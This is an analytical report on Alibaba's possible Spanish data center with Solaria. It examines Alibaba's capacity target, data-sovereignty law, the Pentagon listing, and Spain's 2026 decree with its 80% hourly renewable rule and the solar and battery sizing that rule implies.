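On 22 September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company planned to have more than 20 GW of data center capacity worldwide by 2032. The state newspaper China Daily reported the speech in *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026).

All of Spain's data centers had 439 MW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Tech Show Madrid's *Spain DC forecasts €66.9 billion in investment in data centers in Spain* (2026), which summarizes an industry association's annual report. Alibaba's target is about 45 times as large. A 200 MW site, the size of Solaria's project at Puertollano, would be a very large data center for Spain but would supply 1% of what Alibaba wants. There is no known breakdown of the target by country, and most of the capacity could be in China.

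The most recent investment figure from Alibaba itself is a budget of 53 billion dollars for AI and cloud infrastructure. The budget dates from February 2025 and covers three years, so it ends well before 2032. Alibaba repeated the figure when it opened its Amsterdam region, in a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Cloud Launches First Public Cloud Region in the Netherlands* (2026).

Alibaba's budget would cover only part of its 20 GW target. Solaria's planned complex in Uruguay would cost roughly 7 to 10 million euros per MW, depending on which report of its size is right. At that rate, 20 GW would cost 140 to 200 billion euros, three or four times Alibaba's budget. The comparison is rough because the Uruguayan figure includes a solar plant and the cost of servers varies a lot. Alibaba also has many data centers and can rent others. To reach the target, it will still have to spend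 much more than it has announced or rely heavily on other companies' buildings.

Citigroup estimated that 20 GW could support about 160 billion dollars of cloud revenue from outside customers in fiscal year 2033 (reported in Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). That is 8 million dollars a year per megawatt. At 50 euros per MWh, electricity for one megawatt at full load would cost about 440,000 euros a year, or around 6% of the revenue.

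If Citigroup is roughly right, Alibaba should care more about getting power soon than about getting it cheaply. For a 100 MW data center, a price cut of 10 euros per MWh would save almost 9 million euros a year. Opening a year late would postpone about 800 million dollars of revenue. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the delay would cost as much as the cheaper electricity would save in several years. This makes a site with a working grid connection more attractive than a low price on solar power alone.

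Alibaba needs chips as well as electricity. China Daily connects the target to Chinese companies' efforts to depend less on foreign technology because the US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On the day of Wu's speech, Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, presented the Zhenwu V900, a new AI processor with three times the computing performance of the previous model. It is unclear whether Alibaba plans to use it in Europe.

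### What Alibaba wants from European data centers

When Alibaba opened its Amsterdam region, it said the benefits included lower latency and better disaster recovery. Latency is the delay between a user's request and the server's response, and it grows with distance. The company also mentioned customers that need their data stored and processed in the Netherlands or elsewhere in Europe.

Another motive is to sell access to Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Alibaba earns little from a European company that does this. It earns more if the company runs Qwen on Alibaba's servers, but a company with strict data rules may do so only if those servers are in Europe.

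Some of the customers in the Amsterdam release fit this explanation. The Dutch company orq.ai offers its customers Qwen models through Alibaba's platform while keeping their data in the EU. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, was exploring using Qwen in its coding assistant, running either in a nearby cloud or on the programmer's own computer. In September Alibaba also announced plans for much larger Qwen models, according to Euronews' *Alibaba’s AI push reaches deeper into Europe with new cloud regions* (2026). Larger models are harder for customers to run themselves, so they should bring more business to Alibaba's data centers.

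Chinese cloud companies used to work abroad mainly for Chinese businesses. Chen Jing, a researcher at a Chinese technology think tank, told Ma of Global Times that they now also compete for local companies' business, which puts Alibaba in more direct competition with Amazon. Chen also said they are expanding partly to secure computing and power, which supports the idea that Alibaba chooses locations for their electricity as well as their customers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper that tends to present such expansion favorably, but Chen's explanation is consistent with the customers Alibaba has named.

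Alibaba also has to compete with the American companies for data center space. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, describes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as major owners of European data centers and the biggest renters of space in other companies' data centers. Landlords often lease to them to get a quicker return on their investment. Alibaba could therefore have trouble finding a large block of space, even in data centers already under construction.

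### The search in Spain

Economía Digital reported on 10 September 2026 that three Chinese companies, Alibaba, TikTok and Temu, had been sounding out the Spanish market for some time before they stepped up their search for capacity there. Their needs probably differ. TikTok, a video app, and Temu, a shopping app, need servers for their own users. Alibaba has shopping sites too, but it also rents computing power to other companies.

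The report predates Bloomberg's story, so it is fairly good evidence that Alibaba wanted capacity in Spain, but it does not confirm the talks with Solaria. The same people could have spoken to both outlets, since few landlords, brokers and energy companies would know about such a search.

Merlin, the property company that buys connected sites from Solaria, had said a few days earlier that it saw Chinese technology companies and large AI companies as a new kind of customer for its data centers, according to Economía Digital's *Merlín detecta un nuevo perfil para sus centros de datos* (2026). Merlin rents out space, so it has a reason to make demand look strong. Still, Alibaba could become its tenant at one of the sites that Solaria supplies.

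The usual argument for building data centers in Spain is cost. *The Rise of Data Centres in Spain*, an overview by the international law firm Bird & Bird, attributes the growth of the Spanish industry to the country's location and to energy and land that are much cheaper than in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin. Alibaba's European regions are in all of these cities except Dublin. The cities are the industry's traditional centers, with many customers and network cables nearby, but power and land there are often scarce as well as expensive. A data center in Spain, and probably one in Finland, would let Alibaba expand outside them.

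The other motives do less to explain why Alibaba is looking in Spain in particular. Paris is about 1,050 km from Madrid, and a signal in a fiber-optic cable takes only about 10 milliseconds to make the round trip. Real cables are less direct, so 20 milliseconds may be more realistic. That delay matters for some services, such as online games and certain financial systems, but a user waiting a second or more for an AI model's answer would hardly notice it.

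Data rules don't usually require a site in Spain. A Spanish company that needs to keep its data in the EU can use Alibaba's sites in Frankfurt, Paris or Amsterdam. Magnific, an image platform with Spanish roots, had built Alibaba's models into its service by the time the Amsterdam region opened. Some Spanish public bodies and banks may want their data kept in Spain, but they are among the customers most likely to worry about a Chinese supplier.

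Alibaba is probably interested in Spain more for affordable power and space than for Spanish customers, which would also explain why it might talk to an energy company. If so, it could easily build somewhere else, because many AI jobs can run in any country with enough electricity. Spain would have to compete on price and speed with places such as Finland.

Alibaba would also face competition within Spain. *Las tecnológicas estadounidenses elevan su apuesta por los centros de datos españoles* (2026), published by the same newspaper ten days after its report on the Chinese companies, attributed growing American demand for Spanish data center space to AI and a shortage of capacity in the US. Amazon and Microsoft already have large projects in Aragon, in the northeast, while most rented space is around Madrid. The industry association expects Spain's capacity to grow almost sixfold by 2030,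 to around 2,500 MW. But the grid has to supply all of those sites, and landowners with a valid connection can choose among several wealthy customers. Solaria could use American interest to get better terms from Alibaba, or decide that it doesn't need Alibaba.

### Chinese law and European data

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Critics of Chinese cloud companies fear that the government could use this law to order Alibaba to hand over European customers' data, or to interrupt its service during a conflict. Their objection concerns how Alibaba would respond to such an order, so it applies even if the company has done nothing wrong.

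Alibaba has publicly responded in Europe by promising to store data locally and comply with local rules. In its press release on the Paris region, it described infrastructure designed for "strict data privacy and sovereignty" and in line with European standards on cybersecurity and resilience. EU data protection law also restricts transfers of personal data ordered by foreign authorities, so a European subsidiary could break the law by obeying a Chinese order.

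These measures solve only part of the problem. A parent company in China could still control the software or the staff with access to data stored in Amsterdam. Encryption can protect stored files if only the customer has the key. It helps much less when a customer sends text to Qwen on Alibaba's servers, because the model normally has to process the text in readable form.

Alibaba's Apsara Stack goes further by letting customers run the company's cloud software on their own premises. Alibaba markets it to banks, telecom companies and public bodies that want to keep control of their equipment. They would still have to trust the software and its updates. And because the equipment is in the customer's building, Apsara Stack would not make a large Alibaba data center in Spain more acceptable.

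American cloud companies face a similar objection because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that these companies store abroad. The main difference is political, since American companies can challenge such demands in independent courts and most European countries are military allies of the US. A Spanish official who wanted full European control would have reason to worry about both American and Chinese companies, while one mainly concerned about espionage by a rival power would worry more about Alibaba.

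### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a US defense law. Alibaba had appeared briefly on a version published in February. The June update added 65 entities, 48 of them subsidiaries of companies already on the list, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

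Fortune (2026) reported that the list had few immediate legal effects, although the Pentagon increasingly uses it to keep companies out of military contracts and research funding. The list does not generally ban doing business with Alibaba. Alibaba's New York shares were down about 1% that afternoon.

Alibaba denied the accusation and sued later in June. A spokesperson called the decision "arbitrary and capricious" and said Alibaba was not a military company or part of any program to merge civilian and military technology, as Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) reported. The company also complained of damage to its reputation and its relationships with American businesses. Alibaba argued in its petition that the listing had "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process, according to KIRO 7 (2026).

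The court has so far sided with Alibaba on a narrower question, which concerns a related rule that threatened lobbying firms with the loss of their defense clients if they also worked for a listed company. Dozens of lobbyists stopped working for Alibaba. In July Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily suspended the rule for Alibaba, as Fortune (2026) reported. In October a federal judge ruled that the government could not deny companies Pentagon contracts just because their lobbyists also represented Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). That ruling makes it easier for Alibaba to hire lobbyists in Washington to contest its listing, but does not decide whether the company belongs on the list.

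The Pentagon's list has no legal force in Spain, and Solaria would be selling to Alibaba, not buying from it. The list could affect Alibaba's European customers more. From 2027, the Pentagon's restrictions should also cover products and services that come from listed companies but are bought through other suppliers. A European manufacturer with US military contracts might therefore avoid Alibaba Cloud even for work unrelated to defense, so that it doesn't have to prove that this work is separate from its military contracts.

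### European and Spanish policy

European rules on Chinese technology began with telecom networks. In 2020 EU countries agreed on recommended measures for 5G mobile networks, including restrictions on suppliers they consider high-risk. In 2023 the European Commission said Huawei and ZTE pose greater risks than other suppliers. Those decisions did not cover Alibaba or cloud services.

The EU is supporting up to seven AI gigafactories, and its call for proposals excludes Chinese companies but admits American, British, Japanese and Indian ones, according to Economía Digital's *La Unión Europea veta a las empresas chinas* (2026). This affects Solaria because it was discussing a role in Spain's planned gigafactory, which Alibaba could not join as a partner. But the exclusion applies to a publicly supported program and does not prevent a Chinese company from renting or building a data center with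 its own money.

Spain's government has encouraged Chinese investment in general. The China department of its investment agency, ICEX, worked with the consulting firm KPMG on *Chinese FDI in Spain* (2026), a survey of senior executives at Chinese-owned companies about the Spanish business climate and their growth plans. This shows that the government wants to keep Chinese investors, but it is weak evidence of its attitude toward Chinese data centers, which raise security questions that factories and shops usually do not.

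The Spanish government's clearest statement of its position on data centers is a draft decree that it opened to public comment in August 2026. Only companies subject to EU law could operate the data centers and control the data connected with their operation, according to the digital ministry's website (digital.gob.es, 2026). The ministry presented this as a matter of resilience and digital sovereignty and said Spain was acting ahead of measures still under debate in the EU. The requirement would also apply to American cloud companies, so the draft alone is not evidence that the government wants to keep Alibaba out.

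## Spain's decree on data centers, from the August draft to the November approval

On 20 November 2026, the day the government approved its decree, Sara Aagesen, the minister for the ecological transition, said Spain had granted grid permits for about 15 GW of data centers and projects for another 20 GW were waiting, according to Público's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). Spain's average electricity consumption is just under 30 GW, so the sites with permits could raise it by about half if they all ran at full load.

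Most of the grid permits will probably never be used. Spain's AI strategy assumes 2.5 GW of computing capacity in 2030, which would need 3.5 to 4 GW from the grid, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno plantea impulsar los centros de datos sostenibles, eficientes y soberanos* (2026). The permits cover about four times that demand. In August the ministry had put the permits granted since 2021 at a little over 12 GW, so either the total grew quickly or the two ministries counted differently. Slaughter and May's figure of 8.7 GW in requests must be older or narrower in scope than both.

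### The government's reasons

Data centers use almost as much power at night as during the day. Unlike electric cars or heat pumps, they don't replace anything that burned fossil fuel. If Spain doesn't build renewable plants to match, it has to run its gas plants more. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour usually sets that hour's market price, so running gas plants more would raise the price for everyone.

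Europa Press' *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) reports that the government put this cost at 5 billion euros and gave it as the reason for acting. Qué!'s *Real decreto de centros de datos* (2026) gives the same amount per year. Spread over Spain's yearly consumption of roughly 250 million MWh, that would come to about 20 euros per MWh. An increase of that size is more plausible if developers build most of the 15 GW than if they build only the 4 GW in the AI strategy.

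Solaria's chief executive also expects new demand to raise prices, but he welcomes it because his company sells power.

The decree's legal basis is Royal Decree-law 7/2026, which the government passed in March 2026 in response to the energy crisis in the Middle East. The law firm Andersen (2026) explains that the decree-law called for a later royal decree setting sustainability criteria for data centers, including new renewable generation, hourly matching, and efficient use of energy and water. A project that failed to meet the criteria could lose its access and connection permit. The decree-law also created rules giving strategic projects high priority, which could push an ordinary data center further back in the queue at a crowded substation.

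### The August draft

On 27 August the government opened a draft of the decree to public comment under an urgent procedure. The draft applied to data centers above 1 MW and mainly required them to cover at least 80% of their consumption in every hour of operation with renewable power produced in that same hour. The requirement would remain in force until renewables supplied more than 90% of Spain's electricity. Spanish law sets a target of at least 74% for 2030, according to BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 41/2026, de 20 de noviembre* (2026), so the requirement would probably have lasted well into the 2030s.

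The operator also had to match each new megawatt of consumption with a new megawatt of renewable capacity, installed in the 18 months before the data center opened. It could do this through self-consumption or a power purchase agreement.

This condition mattered for the talks between Alibaba and Solaria because the August text was still the latest version when Bloomberg reported the talks on 2 October. Under the 18-month limit, none of the solar plants that Solaria was operating at the end of 2025 would have counted for a data center that opened after June 2027, and Alibaba was unlikely to open a Spanish region before late 2027. Solaria would have had to offer Alibaba plants it had only just finished or had not yet built.

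The requirement was stricter than the existing rules for renewable hydrogen, to which the ministry compared it. EU law lets a hydrogen producer count plants up to 36 months older than its own facility, and it requires only monthly matching until 2030. A producer that ignores the rules can still make hydrogen but can't market it as renewable. A Spanish data center that broke the August rules would have paid rising grid charges and could eventually have lost its connection.

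Developers with projects already under way had six months to prove that they complied, or three if they were waiting for a tender for grid capacity. They could also give up their permits and get their deposits back. The government presumably hoped that developers with no customer or financing would take this offer and free up capacity for others.

### The October revision

The government published a revised text on 26 October, just over three weeks after the report of the talks. It kept the 80% share but gave data centers five years to reach it in every hour, as El Español's *El Gobierno mantiene el pulso a los centros de datos* (2026) reported. In exchange, they would be the first consumers to lose power if the grid failed.

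Grid operators sometimes have to cut demand within seconds, for example when a large power plant or line fails. Automatically disconnecting a few data centers of 100 MW or more would do this faster than cutting off thousands of homes. Data centers normally have backup batteries and diesel generators, so a short interruption shouldn't stop their servers. But the data center's operator would depend on this backup more often, and customers of a cloud region expect it to be available almost all the time. A site that mainly trains AI models could tolerate interruptions better, since training can resume from a saved state.

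The revision also raised the general threshold from 1 MW to 10 MW, according to Arantxa G. (2026) in *Centros de datos*. This spared many small data centers but would not have helped Alibaba or Solaria, because even the first phase of the 2024 plan for Puertollano was 40 MW.

The industry rejected the new text the next day. El Español's *El sector de los centros de datos rechaza el remozado 'decretazo'* (2026) quoted one reaction: "They let us choose the rope to hang ourselves with". Companies complained of discrimination and questioned whether the procedure was legal. They wanted the energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, to review the text again, and they planned to inform the European Commission, according to Economía Digital's *Los centros de datos ven inviable el nuevo decreto* (2026).

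Not everyone who commented on the August draft wanted it weakened. Fundación Renovables, which promotes renewable energy, submitted its *Alegaciones al proyecto del Real Decreto* (2026) to help make the decree an "effective, ambitious and pioneering" tool.

### What the government approved

The official gazette published the final text on 21 November as Royal Decree 1032/2026, and it took effect the next day. The fullest account of its contents is *España activa el nuevo marco de centros de datos* (2026), an unofficial digest by BOE sin paja. The decree covers data centers with at least 10 MW of access capacity. The capacities of facilities with the same location and owner are added together, so a developer cannot avoid the decree by dividing a large site into small ones. Defense, civil protection, public security and critical operators are exempt.

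The renewable rule consists of two tests, each set at 80% of consumption:

- **New generation:** The data center must get this share from its own renewable plants or from long-term purchases of renewable power.
- **Hourly matching:** Renewable plants must produce this share in the same hour in which the data center uses it.

A data center that bought the output of enough new solar plants could pass the first test by reaching 80% over the year, but fail the second, hourly test because it still ran mostly on other power at night. The hourly test is therefore harder for a supplier like Solaria.

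The purchases must be of renewable energy produced in Spain, according to *El Gobierno establece criterios de sostenibilidad para los centros de datos* (2026) by Civio, a Spanish organization that monitors the gazette. Neither Civio nor BOE sin paja mentions the August draft's 18-month limit, so the decree may define new generation differently. The definition determines which of Solaria's plants a data center can use.

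The full 80% does not apply immediately. Civio and BOE sin paja both describe transition periods, though ECOticias' *Los grandes centros de datos tendrán que gastar menos agua y energía* (2026) gives the impression that it applies at once. BOE sin paja also mentions a special regime called SRAP, which in Spanish grid rules normally refers to automatic power reduction. This is probably the final form of the October bargain, with easier renewable targets for data centers that agree to automatic power cuts.

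The decree also sets interim limits on energy and water use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers, may not exceed 1.25, so cooling and other overheads may add at most a quarter to what the computers use. Water use may not exceed 100 liters per MWh. If that refers to the energy used by the computers, a 200 MW data center at full load could use about 140 million liters a year. An EU labeling system should replace both limits in August 2027. Civio reports that data centers will then need the top grade for water within a year of opening, while the energy requirement will apply after two years and vary with the local climate.

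### What it costs to miss the targets

A data center that misses the renewable targets must pay compensation of up to 25 euros per MWh for the first test and 16 euros for the second. The grid operators will charge provisional amounts every month and settle the final ones by 31 March of the following year.

If the two charges are cumulative and apply to each missing MWh, a 200 MW data center running at full load with no qualifying renewable power would pay about 57 million euros a year. That is 41 euros per MWh on 80% of its annual consumption, or about 1.4 million MWh. If it passed the first test but covered only 40% of its consumption hour by hour, it would be short by 0.7 million MWh and pay about 11 million euros.

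Industry representatives called the approved decree a "de facto ban", according to Qué!'s *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). The charges alone don't support that description. They would add at most about 33 euros to the cost of each MWh consumed, which is a lot when electricity costs 50 euros per MWh, but the charges would take only about 4% of the revenue per megawatt that Citigroup's estimate implies for Alibaba. Alibaba could afford this if the alternative were a long delay, though companies that earn less per megawatt would find it harder.

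The description fits the August draft better, because that draft applied the full requirement from the start and noncompliant data centers could have lost their connection. The March decree-law still allows that penalty. If the approved decree applies it to missed renewable targets, and not only to false declarations or similar breaches, data centers would face a much greater risk than the charges alone.

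The compensation also depends on a second law, Royal Decree-law 41/2026, which the government approved on the same day to give the penalties and compensation the legal status they needed. Its official title refers only to emissions trading, but BOE sin paja's *España activa por decreto-ley el nuevo régimen europeo de emisiones* (2026) lists data centers among those affected. Unlike a royal decree, which needs no vote in parliament, a decree-law lapses unless Congress confirms it within 30 days. If parliament is dissolved for an election, a standing committee votes instead. If the vote failed, the renewable targets would still formally apply, but the government might have no valid way to charge for missing them.

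### Deadlines for projects with permits

The decree reaches back to projects that developers started before it existed. Counting from 22 November 2026, the periods in BOE sin paja's digest give these approximate dates:

- **22 February 2027:** Applicants still waiting for a permit must show that they meet the requirements.
- **22 May 2027:** Holders of permits for data centers that are not yet connected must do the same.
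- **22 November 2027:** Data centers that host high-security public systems must have adapted.
- **End of 2028:** The first transition phase for new generation and hourly matching ends, and the SRAP requirements rise from 2029.
- **End of 2030:** Data centers that use the SRAP regime must be in operation.
- **January 2032:** Data centers connected before 2029 move to the general rules on energy efficiency.

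At the first two dates, developers mostly have to submit declarations and commitments. By May 2027 they need a credible plan for getting renewable power, but not a finished solar plant, which makes a supplier with new projects more useful to them. If an Alibaba data center opened in 2029, the first transition phase would already be over.

The May date probably applies to any permits Solaria obtained for the connections that Red Eléctrica confirmed in 2025, since none of the data centers those connections would serve is known to be running. If Solaria sold such a site to Alibaba in early 2027, the two companies would have to agree quickly on who would make the commitments and who would pay if the commitments were not met.

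The March decree-law added other deadlines, and a permit lapses automatically if its holder misses one. According to Latham & Watkins' *New Grid Access Rules in Spain*, consumers that already had a permit but no network access contract had to pay 10% of the cost of the connection works within twelve months of 7 November 2025, or of the permit if that came later. They must also sign a contract commissioning the connection project by 22 March 2029 and a technical access contract by 22 March 2030.

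The first payment for a permit from mid-2025 was due on 7 November 2026, five weeks after the talks were reported. That deadline would have given a landowner with such a permit good reason to look for a customer in the autumn, though there is no evidence that it influenced Solaria. Any buyer would want proof of the payment before relying on the permit.

Power plants also have deadlines, and the March decree-law, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2026), exceptionally extended one of them for plants that already had permits. Solaria still lost the permits for two solar projects in August.

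### Would a Chinese company's subsidiary be "established in the EU"?

The August draft required the operator of a data center to be established in the EU. It also required the data, metadata and records handled in running the site to stay in the EU. The ministry described permitted operators as entities "subject to EU law". It would check compliance, and a data center that broke the rules could lose its connection.

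It is unclear how much of this the government kept. BOE sin paja describes the approved rule only for systems in the highest category of Spain's National Security Framework, which sets security standards for public bodies and their suppliers. Public bodies must keep these systems' data, including copies and backups, in the EU or the European Economic Area. They must also limit operations from other countries and protect the systems against foreign demands for data. Civio says, less specifically, that "certain" data cannot leave the EU.

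If the rule covers only these systems, Alibaba could run a Spanish data center for companies and not offer it for the most sensitive public work. But BOE sin paja warns investors that projects without European control will find it harder to connect to the grid, without saying which provision causes this. The wider operator rule may therefore have survived in some form.

Even the August wording would probably have let in a European subsidiary of Alibaba. The closest legal definition is in Article 54 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which determines which companies have the right to set up business in other EU countries. A company must meet two conditions:

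1. It was formed under the law of a member state.
2. It has its "registered office, central administration or principal place of business within the Union".

Neither condition concerns who owns the company. A Dutch subsidiary with an office in Amsterdam would qualify even if Alibaba owned all of it. The phrase "subject to EU law" doesn't exclude it, because EU law applies to any company operating in the EU. The usual test in data protection law is looser and requires only real activity through a stable arrangement, so a branch can be enough.

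In a 2023 case, Xella Magyarország, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a company's ownership does not matter under Article 54. Hungary had blocked a Hungarian company from buying a quarry business because the buyer's group had a parent in Bermuda. The court ruled that the buyer was still an EU company and that securing the local supply of gravel, sand and clay was not a strong enough reason to block the purchase.

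This does not guarantee Alibaba's access. Article 54 defines companies only for the purposes of the treaty's chapter on establishment, so Spain could use a stricter definition in its decree, such as one requiring that nobody outside the EU control the operator. A Dutch subsidiary of Alibaba could challenge such a rule, but Spain would have a much better security argument for a large data center than Hungary had for a quarry. The ministry's August wording was much weaker than the EU's call for AI gigafactories, which shows how officials exclude Chinese companies when they mean to.

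Spain's screening of foreign investment could be a larger obstacle. Investors from outside the EU generally need approval to take control of a Spanish company in a sensitive area such as data storage. Alibaba would be less likely to need approval if it only bought electricity or rented space from Solaria.

### Why storage in Europe does not settle who can reach the data

A rule about where servers are located doesn't prevent an engineer with the right password from reading a file on one of them from another continent. The file stays on the server, but its contents appear on a screen in a country with different laws.

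Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with this problem in a May 2025 decision on TikTok. The commission is TikTok's main EU regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. During the inquiry, TikTok told the commission that it did not store European users' data in China. But employees in China could remotely view some of the data on servers elsewhere.

The commission treated this access as a transfer of data to China. TikTok therefore had to show that the data would have essentially the same protection there as in the EU, despite Chinese laws such as those on counter-espionage and terrorism. The commission found that TikTok had not shown this and fined it 530 million euros, 485 million for the transfers and 45 million for not informing users properly. It also gave the company six months to comply or stop the transfers.

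TikTok responded that the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European data and that it would appeal. Shortly before the decision, it had told the commission that a small amount of European data had been on servers in China after all.

The servers in the case were outside Europe, so the case did not test a system that stores everything in the EU. The reasoning would still apply to such a system, because the finding depended on where the employees were. If Alibaba's engineers in China could read personal data in a Spanish data center, Alibaba would have to provide the same proof.

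The ministry evidently understood this in August, since its draft also required effective control of access from other countries and measures against foreign demands that EU law does not support. But the draft protected the data that the operator handled in running the site, such as access logs. Whether that included a cloud customer's files, which are usually the worry when the provider is Chinese, is less clear.

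### Objections and the government's answers

The most common objection to the decree is that it puts investment at risk. Economía Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026) warned that it threatened 67 billion euros, and El Español's *El Gobierno arriesga 66.900M de inversión extranjera con el decreto* (2026) put the figure at 66.9 billion. According to Tech Show Madrid, that is the total investment through 2030 that the industry association Spain DC had forecast in its annual report. All of it would be lost only if the decree stopped every project, so the figure is an upper limit on the loss.

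The ministry's answer is that Spain has several times as many permits as the AI strategy needs, so it can choose the data centers that bring the most benefit for the least environmental harm. The country could indeed lose three quarters of the permitted capacity and still have enough for 2030. But the permit total doesn't show which projects would leave. Developers of speculative projects might keep their permits as long as they can, while a company such as Alibaba, with money and a choice of countries, could go to Finland instead.

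Another objection is that nobody can comply. Before the October revision, Begoña Villacís of Spain DC called the decree a veto for this reason, according to El Español. The government partly addressed this with the longer transition and the higher threshold. How close a supplier can get to 80% in every hour depends on how much solar, wind and storage it builds.

The regional government of Madrid has opposed such rules since an earlier draft in 2025, when it argued that they would make the industry less competitive by tying grid access to environmental obligations that don't exist elsewhere. Madrid has the most existing business to protect, with 54% of Spain's installed data center capacity compared with Catalonia's 12%. Aragon, with its large American projects, has more to lose in new construction. The national government's reply to both is essentially that a region gets the jobs and investment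 from a data center, while consumers across the country would pay for the extra gas.

### Court challenges

Spain DC and the governments of Madrid and Aragon announced that they would challenge the decree in court. The industry also plans to ask for the decree to be suspended while the case is pending, according to El Español's *El sector mantiene el rechazo al decreto de los centros de datos* (2026).

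Challenges to royal decrees go to Spain's Supreme Court. Challengers normally have two months from publication to file, which would be until about 21 January 2027. To suspend the decree, they would have to show that a later victory would come too late to help them. The court would also weigh this against the public interest, and it is usually reluctant to suspend a general regulation. The May 2027 deadline may be their best argument, because a developer that lost its place on the grid might not get it back. The government could answer that a commitment can be reversed.

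Challengers may do better to attack the procedure than the 80% rule itself. The government used an urgent route, changed the text substantially after the public consultation and approved it nine days before a general election. The Council of State, its highest advisory body, had disagreed with it on more than ten points, according to El Español's *El Gobierno aprueba el decreto de centros de datos* (2026). The council's opinion was not binding, but the challengers' lawyers can start from its objections. A court that found a serious procedural defect could annul the decree without deciding whether hourly matching is reasonable.

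The accompanying decree-law is harder to challenge because it has the force of law. Companies cannot challenge it directly, but the regional governments could take it to the Constitutional Court if it affected their powers.

### After the election of 29 November

The next government can change or repeal the decree with another royal decree, again without a vote in parliament. On 5 December, Pedro Sánchez's government, which had approved the decree, was still in office as a caretaker because a new Congress needs weeks to meet and elect a prime minister.

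The conservative People's Party governs both Madrid and Aragon. Its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, was Sánchez's main opponent in the campaign. A Feijóo government would face pressure from the party's regional leaders to soften the rules. It would also have to answer to consumers if data centers then pushed up electricity prices, so it might keep the new generation requirement and relax the hourly one.

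If the decree were repealed, the March decree-law, with its instruction to set renewable criteria and its dates for lapsing permits, would remain until parliament or another decree-law changed it. The EU's rules on reporting energy efficiency would also still apply. A Spanish site would still need a valid permit, but the value of Solaria's new plants and batteries to a customer like Alibaba would depend much more on price.

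## How much solar power and storage an hourly 80% rule requires

Nobody has reported how large Alibaba's data center in Spain would be. If it drew a constant 200 MW, the size once planned for Puertollano, a supplier like Solaria would need about 700 MW of solar panels to cover 80% of its electricity use over a year. Meeting the decree's 80% rule hour by hour through an average December day would take about 1,700 MW of panels and 2,600 MWh of batteries. Adding wind power would lower these amounts considerably. The charges for missing the target are low enough that an operator might choose to miss it in winter.

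### Annual and hourly matching

Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable energy over a year as its site consumes, or a stated share of that amount, no matter when plants produce it. Under hourly matching, power counts only if a plant produces it, or a battery releases it, in the hour the site uses it.

Suppose a 10 MW data center uses 240 MWh a day and buys the same amount from a solar plant that runs for ten hours a day. Its power is 100% renewable when counted annually but only 42% when counted hourly, because the plant covers all of its consumption for ten hours and none for the other fourteen. During those fourteen hours, the data center runs on grid power, which in Spain often includes gas.

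Ireland also has an 80% rule for new data centers, but it uses annual matching and gives the renewable projects six years to start producing, according to Data Centre Review's *Spain proposes 80% hourly renewable rule for data centre grid access*. An Irish data center can therefore meet its target without batteries.

### What counts toward the 80%

The result depends on three details of the Spanish rule.

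The calculations below assume that stored power counts toward the 80% if it came from a qualifying plant. The August draft suggested this, since it required PPAs to run for at least ten years and identify the plants and any storage they covered, according to Data Centre Review. If the approved decree did not count stored power, no amount of solar could meet the rule at night.

ECOticias says the approved rule requires 80% of a data center's power to come from new renewables, counted hour by hour. If so, a data center could not use an old dam or wind farm to fill the gaps in solar power at night. But the decree sets separate charges for new generation and hourly matching, so older plants might still count toward the hourly test, which would make the rule much easier to meet.

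The 80% could apply to each hour separately, as in the August draft, or to the year's total consumption, counting only what renewables covered in the hour it was used. In the second case, a data center could make up for low coverage in December by covering 100% in June.

Nuclear power does not count under any reading of the 80% rule, although it runs at night and emits almost no carbon. The EU's new efficiency label for data centers does treat it as low-emission electricity, as the economist Rodríguez Rodríguez (2026) points out in *Una nota sobre las implicaciones del Proyecto de Real Decreto*.

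### The annual calculation

A constant 200 MW over the 8,760 hours in a year comes to 1.75 million MWh, and 80% of that is 1.40 million MWh. Generating that much takes 700 MW of panels at 2,000 MWh a year per megawatt, the earlier rule of thumb for central Spain. It would take 780 MW at 1,800 MWh per megawatt, or about 640 MW at 2,200 MWh.

That is 3.5 MW of panels for each megawatt of data center, whereas Solaria usually sells 2 MW. Its standard package for a 200 MW site, with 400 MW of panels, would cover about 46% of consumption. Solaria may have had a little under 800 MW without a PPA in April 2026, so this data center would need nearly all of it. Those plants might also be too old to count.

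### A night in December

To reach 80% in every hour, the supplier has to deliver 160 MW around the clock. This is hardest in midwinter, when nights at Puertollano last about 14.5 hours and the days are the least sunny.

The calculation needs two more assumptions. A megawatt of panels that follow the sun produces about 2.5 MWh on an average December day, a little under half its average for the year. And batteries return about 85% of the energy that goes into them. The daily requirement is then:

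1. By day, the panels supply 160 MW directly for 9.5 hours, or 1,520 MWh.
2. At night, the batteries supply 160 MW for 14.5 hours, or 2,320 MWh.
3. Charging the batteries for this takes about 2,730 MWh.
4. The panels therefore have to produce 4,250 MWh a day, which takes 1,700 MW of them.

If a sunnier December yielded 3 MWh a day, the rule would require about 1,400 MW of solar. Either figure is at least twice what annual matching requires.

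The batteries would need a capacity of about 2,600 MWh, including an allowance for losses and a small reserve. Solaria paid roughly 73,000 euros per MWh for batteries in 2025, based on the total reported in El Español. At that price, which probably covers only the equipment, the batteries would cost about 190 million euros. A broker estimates the full cost at 83,000 euros per MWh, which would bring the total to about 215 million euros. The data center would use almost two thirds of the battery capacity that Solaria aims to have in Spain and Portugal by the end of 2028.

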